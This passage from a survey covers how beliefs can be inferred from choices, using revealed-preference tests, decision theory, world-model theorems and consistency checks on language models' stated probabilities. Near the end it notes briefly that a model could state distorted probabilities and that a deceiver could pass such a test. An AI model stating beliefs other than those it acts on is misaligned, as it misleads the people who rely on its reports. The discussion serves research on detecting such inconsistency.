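State-dependent utility can explain the purchases if its shape, and not just its scale, differs between states. Echenique and Saito show that the test for this weaker theory is the same axiom, except that both quantities in a pair must concern the same state. The $2 portfolio contains more of both contracts, so it would be on the left side of every pair and never on the right. No balanced list therefore exists, and the record passes.

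As an example of such an agent, suppose the model trades for a café that has to pay a $1.30 repair bill whenever it rains. Suppose the value of an extra dollar in rain, multiplied by the probability of rain, is 0.6 when the café has $1.20 and 0.2 when it has $1.40. The corresponding product for a dry day is 0.4 at $0.70 and 0.3 at $2.40. Each product falls as the amount of money rises, and the ratios of rain to dry are 0.6/0.4 and 0.2/0.3, which equal the price ratios in the two purchases. The model's degree of belief in rain remains undetermined, as with any state-dependent utility.

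Wealth that the observer has overlooked can have the same effect. Suppose the café also receives $1 from customers on dry days. On a dry day it then has $1.70 in total after the $1 purchase and $3.40 after the $2 purchase. A degree of belief of 0.4 and a single concave utility function now explain all the trades, provided that an extra dollar is worth 2.25 times as much when the café has $1.20 as when it has $1.40 or more. An experimenter should therefore tell the model that it owns nothing else, and check that the model takes this into account.

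The test also assumes that the trader's belief did not change between purchases. A trader who saw a new forecast in between could reasonably buy both portfolios. With a language model, the experimenter can give identical evidence in every session. This is hard to do with a human trader, who may see other evidence between sessions.

### Measuring the size of a failure

Few real records pass an exact test, so economists have proposed several measures of how far a record is from passing. An example makes these measures easier to compare. If the model had also had $1 for the second purchase and had bought 0.7 rain contracts and 1.2 dry ones, each portfolio would have cost $0.90 at the prices paid for the other, and the record would have violated GARP.

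Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far the budgets must shrink before the cycles disappear. For a fraction e, the chosen portfolio counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which no violation remains. Here it is 0.90, which economists usually interpret as waste of up to a tenth of the budget. Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the model buys 1.5 rain contracts and 0.25 dry ones at the first prices, and one of each at the second. The second portfolio would have cost exactly $1.00 at the first prices, so shrinking that budget even slightly removes the violation. Andrews proves that such ties almost never occur if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range.

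Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. An arbitrageur with access to both markets buys each portfolio for $0.90 in one market and sells it to the model for $1.00 in the other. The profit is $0.20 on the model's $2.00 of spending, so the index is 0.10. The index is positive whenever GARP fails, and it is 0.125 in the case of the tie. But if the model changes its portfolio from one contract of each kind to 1.003 rain contracts and 0.998 dry ones, the tie disappears and the index falls to 0. Andrews considers such jumps a drawback for a measure meant to guide training.

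Both indices concern utility in general, and neither detects the conflict in the original purchases. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, explain that changing the budgets is the wrong repair because expected utility restricts how the relative prices of contracts match the agent's willingness to exchange them, and a smaller budget leaves relative prices unchanged. Their minimal perturbation index instead changes the belief from one purchase to the next and measures the smallest change that makes the record fit. In the example, the degree of belief must be at least 0.6 for one purchase and at most 0.4 for the other, so the odds must differ by a factor of at least 2.25. They show that one can equally interpret the change as an error in the prices or a shock to the value of money.

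The index has a weakness, because it depends on which quantities are larger but not on how much larger they are. If the $1 purchase had been 1.01 rain contracts and 0.985 dry ones, almost a perfect hedge, the factor would still be 2.25. Andrews therefore proposes an index, E, that discounts close comparisons. For a fraction e, a pair is included in the test only if e times the larger quantity exceeds the smaller, and E is the largest e at which the record passes. The ratios 0.7/1.2 and 1.4/2.4 are both about 0.58, so E is 0.58. With the near-hedge, E would rise to 0.98.

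Andrews suggests using 1 − E as a penalty in training, because at fixed prices it changes smoothly as the model adjusts its purchases. For inferring beliefs, the minimal perturbation index seems more useful. If the prices had been $0.501 and $0.499 instead of $0.60 and $0.40, the same quantities would give the same E, even though a change in belief from 0.501 to 0.499 would explain all the trades.

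| Measure | Second budget $2 | Second budget $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index | 1 | 0.90 |
| Money pump index | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cost efficiency for expected utility | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Factor by which the odds must differ | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Andrews's E | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Cost efficiency for expected utility, from work by Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou, shrinks the budgets until one belief and one utility function fit the trades. This is a stricter condition than the absence of cycles.

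### When the odds are unknown

An agent might also have no single degree of belief because it dislikes depending on odds it does not know. Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961 suggested that many people have this attitude, called ambiguity aversion. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, show how it can appear in a trading record. Suppose a draw is red with a known chance of 1/3, and otherwise black or yellow in unknown proportions. In one purchase, black contracts cost less than red ones and yellow contracts cost more. In another, the black and yellow prices are swapped. Both times, the agent buys more red contracts than any other. Preferring red to the cheaper black implies that the agent gives black a chance below 1/3, and preferring red to the cheaper yellow implies the same for yellow. But black and yellow together have a chance of 2/3, so no single belief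 fits both purchases.

These choices pass GARP. They also fit maxmin expected utility, a theory in which the agent considers several probability distributions and judges each portfolio by the distribution that is worst for it. The theory cannot explain the rain trades, however. The $1 portfolio pays more in the rain, so its worst case is the lowest probability of rain that the agent considers, which must be at least 0.6. The worst case for the $2 portfolio is the highest probability of rain, which must be at most 0.4. The lowest probability cannot exceed the highest, so no set of distributions fits both trades. Echenique and Saito prove that with two states and two purchases, maxmin expected utility explains no record that ordinary expected utility cannot.

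Dembo and colleagues applied such tests to 154 people who had each divided 50 budgets among three contracts. They used Polisson, Quah and Renou's method, which fixes the probabilities and checks whether a finite list of payoffs can be given utilities that fit the choices. Unlike Echenique and Saito's test, it does not assume risk aversion. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP perfectly. Nobody satisfied expected utility with equal probabilities, the natural belief because the experiment treated the two uncertain states alike. Allowing unequal probabilities made little difference.

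Approximate fit was more common. Under expected utility, 29% of people had a cost efficiency above 0.9. Under a much broader class of theories that allows for ambiguity aversion, 68% did. Part of this gain is automatic, because a looser theory always fits at least as well. But the share also rose, to 40%, under a specific theory of ambiguity aversion with just one extra parameter.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty*, by Echenique, Imai and Saito, reports that most subjects' choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility. Maxmin, which allows for ambiguity aversion, explained no more of the choices than expected utility did. Subjects did respond to price changes in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not strongly enough to fit it. Most people therefore fail the exact test too, so the size of a language model's failure is more informative than the fact that it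 failed.

### Budgets that can catch an inconsistency

The model could not have failed GARP in the original example, because its $2 budget could buy every $1 portfolio and its $1 budget could not buy any portfolio that used the full $2. A test has power only if inconsistent agents tend to fail it, and Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 measuring power by how often random choices fail. An agent that divided both budgets at random, with every split equally likely, would never fail GARP here but would fail the joint test 22% of the time. Over ten such pairs, each checked separately, it would pass every test about 8% of the time. Checking all 20 purchases together would catch it more often.

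Similar prices also make inconsistency hard to detect. If the prices are the same in both purchases, any two portfolios pass both tests. With $1 budgets and prices of $0.51 and $0.49, swapped in the second purchase, the critical cost efficiency index cannot fall below 0.96, even if the agent spends everything on the more expensive contract each time. With prices of $0.60 and $0.40, it could fall to 0.67. A high index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the prices varied.

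Dembo and colleagues' data allow a demanding test because each person faced 50 budgets with widely varying prices. The third contract also makes the test more powerful. With only two contracts, any record with a cycle of three or more purchases also contains a direct conflict between two purchases, but with three contracts the longer cycle can occur alone.

A model can pass even a powerful test by habit. If it always spends half its money on each of two contracts, it behaves like an agent with logarithmic utility and a degree of belief of 1/2. It would pass at any prices, whether the contracts were on rain in Paris or a meteor strike there. To find out whether a passing record reflects a belief about the event, the experimenter has to vary the event or the evidence and see whether the implied probability changes.

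### Tests on language models

Research on language models has mostly tested only whether their choices fit a utility function. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average cost efficiency exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of people in similar experiments. The model is now old, and Andrews notes that the tests used two goods and fairly few budgets, though Chen and colleagues showed that the tests had enough power for their purposes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that results in this literature vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. According to Andrews, a 2025 study by Wen found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate GARP considerably more.

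In August 2026 Andrews wrote that there seemed to be no revealed-preference test for a belief and a utility function together in language models, and this still appeared to be true in autumn 2026. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers models a choice between portfolios, but it states the expected return and risk of each, so there is no belief to infer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function accounts for a model's average answers. Averaging keeps random variation from counting as a violation. A joint test would need a similar precaution because a model may divide the same budget differently on each run.

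The statistical model in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) comes closest to a joint test. It assumes that the agent has a belief and a utility function and chooses options with higher expected utility more often. Given this assumed form, a parameter α measures how closely the agent follows expected utility, from random choice at 0 to perfect maximisation as α grows without limit. Echenique and Saito's axiom, by contrast, can show that no combination of a belief and a concave utility fits the agent's choices.

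Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, using insurance claims and bets on urns. In simulated data, a realistic number of choices determined α well but constrained belief and utility only loosely, because a change in one could largely offset a change in the other. Adding choices with known probabilities should in principle have separated belief from utility, but it narrowed the utility estimates by less than 1%. A joint test with well-chosen prices could do better, since it can refute every belief at once, as the two rain purchases did. If a record passes the test, though, a wide range of beliefs may still fit it.

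## What does a capable agent's behaviour reveal about its model of the world?

Many learned agents never state a probability or buy a contract. For example, a program that learned to drive a delivery robot by trial and reward only makes the robot turn, climb and wait. An observer can still study the program's policy, the rule that fixes its action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of observations. If the policy works well, the program has presumably learned something about the world, and the observer wants to know what. The oldest result on this question comes from statistics and requires only that the policy isn't plainly wasteful.

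### Wald's complete class theorem

Suppose a program decides each morning whether to cover a café's terrace. It sees a forecast, which is "wet" on 80% of the days that turn out rainy and on 20% of the days that stay dry. Leaving the terrace open in the rain costs $10, and so does covering it on a dry day. Four simple rules are available:

| Rule | Average cost on rainy days | Average cost on dry days |
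|---|---|---|
| Always cover | $0 | $10 |
| Cover if the forecast is wet | $2 | $2 |
| Cover if the forecast is dry | $8 | $8 |
| Never cover | $10 | $0 |

One rule dominates another if its loss is no greater in any state of the world and smaller in at least one. Here, following the forecast dominates doing the opposite. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule has the lowest expected loss for some prior, meaning some set of degrees of belief held before the forecast arrives. It is enough that there are finitely many states, that the agent may choose between rules at random, and that the achievable losses form a closed and bounded set. With infinitely many states, some undominated rules are only limits of such optimal rules. One example is the rule that takes a single noisy measurement of an unknown length as the estimate. With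 normally distributed errors and squared-error loss, this rule is the limit of the optimal rules for flatter and flatter priors, but no proper prior makes it optimal.

A graph of each rule's loss on rainy days against its loss on dry days shows why the finite case works. Random mixtures of the rules fill in the shape between the points. An undominated rule lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting it, and the slope of that line gives the prior odds.

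The slope is often not unique. If q is the program's prior degree of belief in rain, the expected cost is $2 for following the forecast, $10(1 − q) for always covering and $10q for never covering. Following the forecast is therefore best for any q from 0.2 to 0.8, and watching the program do it for a thousand mornings doesn't narrow that range.

The observer must also know the costs. If an open terrace in the rain costs $40 instead of $10, the same behaviour is optimal for any q from about 0.06 to 0.5. The higher cost divides the odds at both ends of the range by four, just as a greater need for money in the rain did with prices.

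A policy that chooses at random can reveal more. Suppose the program covers the terrace whenever the forecast is wet and tosses a coin when it is dry. This is optimal only if q is exactly 0.8, because only then is the program indifferent after a dry forecast. This inference is risky with learned agents, because developers often build randomness into a policy so that it keeps exploring. If the program instead ignores the forecast and covers the terrace on a random half of days, its average cost is $5 in either state. Following the forecast costs less on average in either state, so no prior makes the random policy optimal.

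The theorem places no limit on how wrong the prior may be. A program that always covers the terrace is optimal for any q of 0.8 or more, so it would pass the test even in a desert where it almost never rains. To learn what an agent knows, an observer has to look at how well it does in the actual world.

### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep doing well when its environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's value given its causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside. The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the environment, and the observer knows the agent's utility function.

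Here, an agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under a large family of interventions and random mixtures of them, and is told which change has occurred, an observer can use its policies alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing.

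The proof relies on finding mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. In the version of the café example where both mistakes cost $10, a program that has no forecast and puts the chance of rain at 0.7 will cover the terrace. The experimenter then tells it that, with probability λ, someone will force the weather to be dry. The chance of rain becomes 0.7(1 − λ), and the program should leave the terrace open once this drops below 0.5, at a λ of about 0.29. An observer who finds that switching point can work back to 0.7, whereas the fixed problem gave only a range. Switching points can also reveal causal knowledge, because a program that has learned what causes rain should switch at a different λ if the air pressure is forced down, but not if only a barometer's needle is.

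Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret. They tried the reconstruction on simulated data from 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. The main limits are the number of changes the agent has to handle and the restriction to decisions that don't change the environment, which rules out a delivery robot, for example.

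### Finding a probability with either-or goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study capable agents in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the state, receives a goal and acts without randomising. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

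Suppose a robot that tries to climb an icy ramp reaches the top with probability 0.3. An experimenter who does not know this number can extract it from the policy as follows:

1. Choose a number of attempts, say 50, and a threshold k.
2. Give the robot an either-or goal: turn left now and then reach the top in at most k of 50 attempts, or turn right now and then reach it in more than k.
3. Record only the first turn, which commits the robot to one half of the goal.
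4. Repeat with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the first turn changes from right to left.
5. Subtract a half from the value of k at the change, and divide by 50.

A robot with no failures turns left at the smallest k for which "at most k" successes is more likely than "more than k". With a success rate of 0.3, the chance of at most 14 successes in 50 is 0.447 and the chance of at most 15 is 0.569. The robot therefore changes direction at k = 15, which gives an estimate of 0.29. If its failure rate is 0.3, it may choose the less likely option when the two probabilities are close, but here it still has to change direction at k = 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate of 0.27, 0.29 or 0.31. In either case, the estimate can be made without watching the robot climb.

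The main theorem bounds the error for every transition. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt has two steps, reaching the foot of the ramp and then getting the specified outcome, and the first turn adds one more. For a failure rate of 0.3, the bound is about 0.08. The bound shrinks as depth increases, so even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it is competent at long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with probability 0.001 and an agent that never fails, the bound at this depth is over four times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about the outcome.

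The ratio of k to the number of attempts plays the same role as the price of a bet. The method fails without repeated attempts. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success at goals about the next state places no limits on the transition probabilities. If the probability of each outcome were the same for every action, every policy would be equally good, whatever those probabilities were.

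### What the extracted probabilities describe

Richens and colleagues set out to recover facts about the environment, and they can infer these from the agent's choices because they assume it is competent in that environment. If we instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, which may be false, the same procedure recovers the probabilities in that model, with the same bound. This requires less than Savage's theorem because the agent does not have to rank all possible acts, but the agent must pursue the goal it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations of behaviour are ruled out only because the goal is assumed.

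The experiments illustrate the difference between facts and beliefs. Richens and colleagues generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. They used a simpler extraction procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. When the depth setting was raised from 10 to 600, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.171 to 0.155 for the agents with the least experience, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked fairly well.

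These agents were model-based, in that each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent is known to have, but not that an agent without an explicit model contains one. The error that remains at great depth is probably mostly error in the agents' own models, since longer goals cannot correct what the agents learned from too little data. If so, the procedure measured their beliefs quite well.

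Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small set of goals, and they suggest that learning a few simple tasks could give an agent the knowledge it needs for many others. A sceptic could reply that succeeding at those goals is nearly the same as knowing the probability, so the proof assumes much of its conclusion. A robot that delivers parcels well may be bad at deciding whether it would climb a ramp more than 15 times in 50 attempts. The theorem would then not apply to it, even though it may know the ramp well. The theorem also doesn't establish that an agent uses its model of the world to plan.

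Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the earlier result to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for its first turn always has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices contain no information. The result also holds when the agent sees its surroundings only partly, or not at all. Cifuentes finds this odd and explains it by the form of the goals, which refer to the true state of the world. A blind robot can meet such a goal by wandering about, without knowing it, and only its first turn takes any thought. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also break the result.

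Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces competence at every goal with competence on average. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet between two sides with chances ½ + m and ½ − m. If the agent takes the worse side with probability w, the share of the best achievable success that it loses is

w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

For a 70:30 bet, m is 0.2 and the loss is 0.57w, so an agent that loses 5% takes the worse side less than 9% of the time. For a 51:49 bet, an agent that always takes the worse side still loses less than 4%. Near-even bets therefore reveal little about a slightly careless agent. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

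An undated blog post, *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, describes a similar test of several language models from around 2025. The models had to choose between two bets on a fair 1,024-sided die without writing out any reasoning. One bet paid 50 if the die showed a prime number, and the other paid a varying amount b if it did not. A model that switches at b has an implied probability of b/(50 + b) for a prime. There are 172 primes between 1 and 1,024, so the correct probability is 0.168 and a model should switch when b is about 10.

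Claude Sonnet 4 almost never switched, and its implied probability was around 0.0001. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 erred in the other direction, and Mistral Large varied most. But when the blogger asked for the probability directly, again without reasoning, all the models came close. Claude seemed to bet on the likelier outcome and ignore the payout. The blogger had expected poor results because finding the better bet takes several steps. We can infer an agent's beliefs from its switching point only if the agent is competent at the betting task.

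### Explaining mistakes by false beliefs

Another group of methods infers an agent's beliefs from its mistakes. An agent that acts badly may be choosing sensibly given what it believes about the world. Inverse planning works backwards from actions to the goals and beliefs that would have led a planner to choose them.

Suppose a simulated animal always waits five minutes after emptying a food box before opening it again. Opening the box takes effort, which matters as much to the animal as 0.4 of a portion of food. If the animal believes that the box refills with probability r each minute, it believes there is food after t minutes with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. If it opens the box as soon as this probability exceeds 0.4, waiting exactly five minutes implies that r is between about 0.10 and 0.12. If the true rate is 0.20, the animal underestimates how quickly the box refills.

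The animal could also know the true rate but find the effort of opening the box more unpleasant, enough to offset between 0.59 and 0.67 of a portion. The researcher can separate these explanations by halving the portions. A pessimistic animal should then wait 13 to 16 minutes, while a well-informed one that dislikes the effort should stop opening the box, because even a certain half portion is not worth it.

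Real behaviour is less regular, so researchers look for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. Let θ stand for the parameters of the agent's internal model and its rewards, and let bₜ be the belief that this model implies at time t, given what the agent has seen. The likelihood of the actions a₁, …, a_T is

L(θ) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | bₜ, θ).

Researchers commonly assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(bₜ, aₜ)), where Q is the total future reward the agent expects from the action under its own model, and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. When the researcher cannot see what the agent saw, the likelihood also sums over the observations the agent might have had.

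In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine used behaviour to infer false beliefs about what one's actions do. A person playing a spaceship-landing game, for instance, may misjudge how the thrusters move the craft. The researchers first estimated such beliefs from tasks whose goals they knew, so that they wouldn't mistake a false belief for an unusual goal. They could then replace a player's command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. They tested the method in simulations and with 12 people.

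*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) deals with agents that cannot see everything that matters, such as an animal guessing whether a box contains food. It estimates the agent's rewards and its assumptions about the task together, then reconstructs how its beliefs changed from moment to moment. The test subject was a simulated forager. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to continuous movement. It uses a neural network to learn good policies for a family of internal models, then searches the family for the model that best explains the data. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) tries to separate what an agent cannot see clearly from what it prefers to avoid.

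Simulated agents make good test subjects because the researcher chose their beliefs and can check the answer. With a network that learned its own policy, there may be no such answer, and the best-fitting θ is only the best member of the family the researcher considered. One safeguard is to show whether several explanations remain plausible. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) does this by listing every combination of goal and starting state and reweighting each one after every action, according to how probable that combination made the action. However, the method assumes that the agent knows the true state, so it cannot detect when the agent is mistaken about it.

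An early attempt to study trained networks this way used no planner. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network to predict the behaviour of other artificial agents in small grid worlds, including some that had learned by reinforcement learning. The observing network learned to predict that an agent would head for an object's old location if the object had moved while the agent could not see it. This resembles the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children. Such a prediction doesn't require a theory of the agent's rationality, but it also doesn't provide a degree of belief.

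### Attributing goals and beliefs to any process

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what it takes for any system, from a thermostat to a language model, to count as acting on goals and beliefs. They start from Dennett's idea that an observer may choose to treat a system as an agent. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do after inputs it never receives.

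An observer attributes goals and beliefs to a system by describing an imagined environment, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. This environment responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success, which the system need not notice. It represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to do, and it need not resemble the real surroundings. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success in the imagined environment.

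Under this definition, the beliefs attributed to a system can change even when it observes nothing new. Suppose a program wants at least one of its messages to arrive and never hears whether any did. Route A works with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.5, independently, and a route that works always works. The program sends its first message by A and its second by B. An observer who thinks it wants each message to arrive would conclude that it has become less confident in A for no reason. But the program needs only one message to arrive, so the second matters only if the first failed, and in that case A doesn't work. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always attribute an updated belief that takes account of what the system has observed and assumes that it has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. The observer can instead choose an equivalent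 attribution that updates in the ordinary Bayesian way. Limits on memory can make value-laden filtering fail.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because if success is impossible in the imagined environment, every policy is optimal, even that of a stone. An attribution is more informative if the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that such an attribution exists exactly when the system is deterministic. If a policy that chooses at random among several options is optimal, a policy that always takes the same one of those options is optimal too, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one. Systems with limited memory are an exception, since choosing at random can be their only optimal policy.

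The result concerns the step from a description to a policy, but many descriptions generally fit the same system, even a deterministic one. For example, an observer could attribute to the delivery robot the belief that every action it actually takes has some chance of success and that any other action would remove all chance of later success. Given these beliefs, the robot's policy is the only optimal one, even though they include nothing about ice or ramps.

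## Can one degree of belief explain a language model's answers and decisions?

An observer can ask a language model how likely an event is and compare the answer with what the model does. If the model states a 60% chance of rain and covers the café's terrace, the decision is consistent with the answer, but it would be equally consistent with a degree of belief of 90%, or with a habit of covering the terrace every day. To test whether one degree of belief explains both the answers and the decisions, a researcher needs many cases and a definite account of how the two should be related.

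### An early comparison with next-token probabilities

One early method used next-token probabilities instead of decisions. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, asked models multiple-choice questions, such as what the chance is that a fair die lands on a given face. They also gave the models an unfinished text about the same die, ending "The die lands on face", and recorded the probability of each number as the next token. They called the multiple-choice answer the stated answer and the next-token distribution the revealed belief.

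They tried this on 12 open-weight models from before mid-2024, in more than 500 settings with dice, coins and choices between labelled options. The larger models nearly always answered correctly that each face had a chance of 1/6, but their next-token probabilities usually favoured face 1. If the text mentioned an earlier roll, the probabilities shifted towards or away from its result, even when the text stated that the rolls were independent. The next-token probabilities were more accurate than the stated answers in one setting, where the text said that the roll was even. The models then gave the odd faces almost no probability, but they often answered questions about such rolls incorrectly.

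But as with rain in Paris, next-token probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue. A model could know that the die is fair and still expect the writer to pick a 1, so the skew is weak evidence about its beliefs. Later work instead compares the probabilities a model states with the decisions it makes.

### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask whether a model's stated probability could be the degree of belief of some nearly rational agent that makes the same decisions. The agent may have any utility function that depends only on the action and on whether the event occurs. Without that restriction, any behaviour would fit, because the utility function could reward whatever the model does in each case.

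The method needs cases whose outcomes the researcher knows and the model does not. The researcher asks for the probability in one session and for the decision in another, so that neither response can influence the other. Suppose the café's program goes through 300 past days in this way, with these invented results:

| Stated probability of rain | Days | Share of days covered | Rain on covered days | Rain on open days |
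|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Sufficiency requires that, among days with the same stated probability, the program's action gives no further information about the weather. The record meets this requirement because, in each row, it rained equally often on covered and open days. The stated probabilities are inaccurate, since it rained on only 40% of the days when the program stated a 50% chance of rain, but an agent can sincerely hold inaccurate beliefs.

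Suppose that in the 0.50 row it had rained on 70% of the covered days and 10% of the open ones. The row's overall rate of rain would still be 40%, but someone who could see whether the terrace was covered would forecast rain much better than someone who had only the program's stated probability. The program would have made its decisions using information that its stated probability left out.

Monotonicity requires that, as the program's stated probability of rain rises, it more often chooses the action that is worth more in the rain. In the table, the share of covered days rises from 20% to 50% to 90%. If it had gone from 20% to 10% to 90%, no fixed preference about covering could have explained both the fall and the rise.

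With more than two actions, an individual share may rise and then fall. Suppose the program can also ask the manager, and behaves as follows:

| Stated probability of rain | Cover | Ask | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Let d be how much more an action is worth in the rain than on a dry day. Only relative values matter, so the researcher can set d to 0 for leaving the terrace open and 1 for covering it. If d is 0.5 for asking, the average d of the program's choices is 0.25 in the top row, 0.50 in the middle and 0.80 at the bottom. The average rises with each row, so the record passes. A linear program finds the values of d that maximise the smallest step between neighbouring rows. Here the best d for asking is about 0.55, which makes the smallest step about 0.27. If this maximum were negative, no values of d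 would fit the record.

### What the theorem proves

Yamin and colleagues define "nearly rational" broadly. For a degree of belief p, let U(a, p) be the expected utility of action a. The agent chooses the probabilities q(a) of its actions to maximise

Σₐ q(a) U(a, p) − C(q),

where C is a convex penalty that can make the agent randomise or stick to old habits. If C is Σ q ln q, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, which is the standard model of noisy choice in economics. If C measures the distance from a default policy, the agent resembles a language model whose training rewarded good answers but also kept it close to its earlier behaviour. Other choices of C describe agents that dislike ambiguity or pay limited attention.

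According to the theorem, the record could have come from an agent of this kind whose beliefs are the stated probabilities if and only if sufficiency and monotonicity both hold. Sufficiency is necessary because the evidence affects such an agent's choice only through p, so once p is fixed, any remaining variation in its actions is chance.

To see why monotonicity is necessary, let q be the best choice at p and q′ the best choice at a higher probability p′. Neither can be improved by switching to the other, so

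Σ q U(p) − C(q) ≥ Σ q′ U(p) − C(q′),

Σ q′ U(p′) − C(q′) ≥ Σ q U(p′) − C(q).

Adding the two lines cancels the penalties and leaves Σ (q′ − q)(U(p′) − U(p)) ≥ 0. For an event that either happens or doesn't, raising the probability from p to p′ changes each action's expected utility by (p′ − p)d, so the average d must be at least as high under q′ as under q. The converse relies on a theorem of Ralph Tyrrell Rockafellar, which shows that any monotone pattern of this sort can be generated by some convex penalty.

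A researcher may still learn little from a record that satisfies both conditions. A program that never covers the terrace satisfies them whatever probabilities it states, as would an agent that finds covering too expensive at any chance of rain. It therefore matters whether a model's choices always shift in the expected direction as its stated probability rises, or merely never shift in the wrong one.

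A record can also meet the conditions when the stated probabilities are uniformly distorted. Suppose the program's degree of belief is always twice the number it states. The number then contains the same information and puts the days in the same order, so the record passes. An agent whose beliefs matched the stated numbers, and who minded a wet terrace correspondingly more, would act the same way, as in other cases where a difference in values offsets a difference in beliefs. Yamin and colleagues give as one reason for their work that fine-tuning might teach models to state systematically distorted probabilities, but a distortion that preserves the order would still meet their conditions.

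They acknowledge that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass the test. The test can detect a model that states low probabilities of illness for patients it believes to be ill and then diagnoses them as ill anyway, but not one that acts on the false numbers for as long as the test lasts. It can therefore show that the stated probabilities are not the beliefs behind the decisions, but a pass only means that they could be.

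### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used records of heart disease and diabetes, and two networks of probabilities that a paediatric expert had built for fever and for infant crying. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each task, each model saw 200 cases five times. It gave a probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate session, classified the patient as ill or not ill, or made no decision.

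All 16 combinations of model and task failed the statistical test of sufficiency. To judge how large the failures were, the researchers trained a separate statistical model to predict the patients' true conditions, first from the stated probability alone and then from the stated probability and the action together. The first column of numbers below is the average reduction in squared error from adding the action. The second is the average smallest step in the monotonicity test.

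| Model | Gain from knowing the action | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The gain from adding the action varied widely between tasks, averaging 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. The largest gain was about 30%, for Llama on diabetes. In half of the 16 combinations the gain was not clearly above zero, so much of the information that the statistical test detected was of little practical use.

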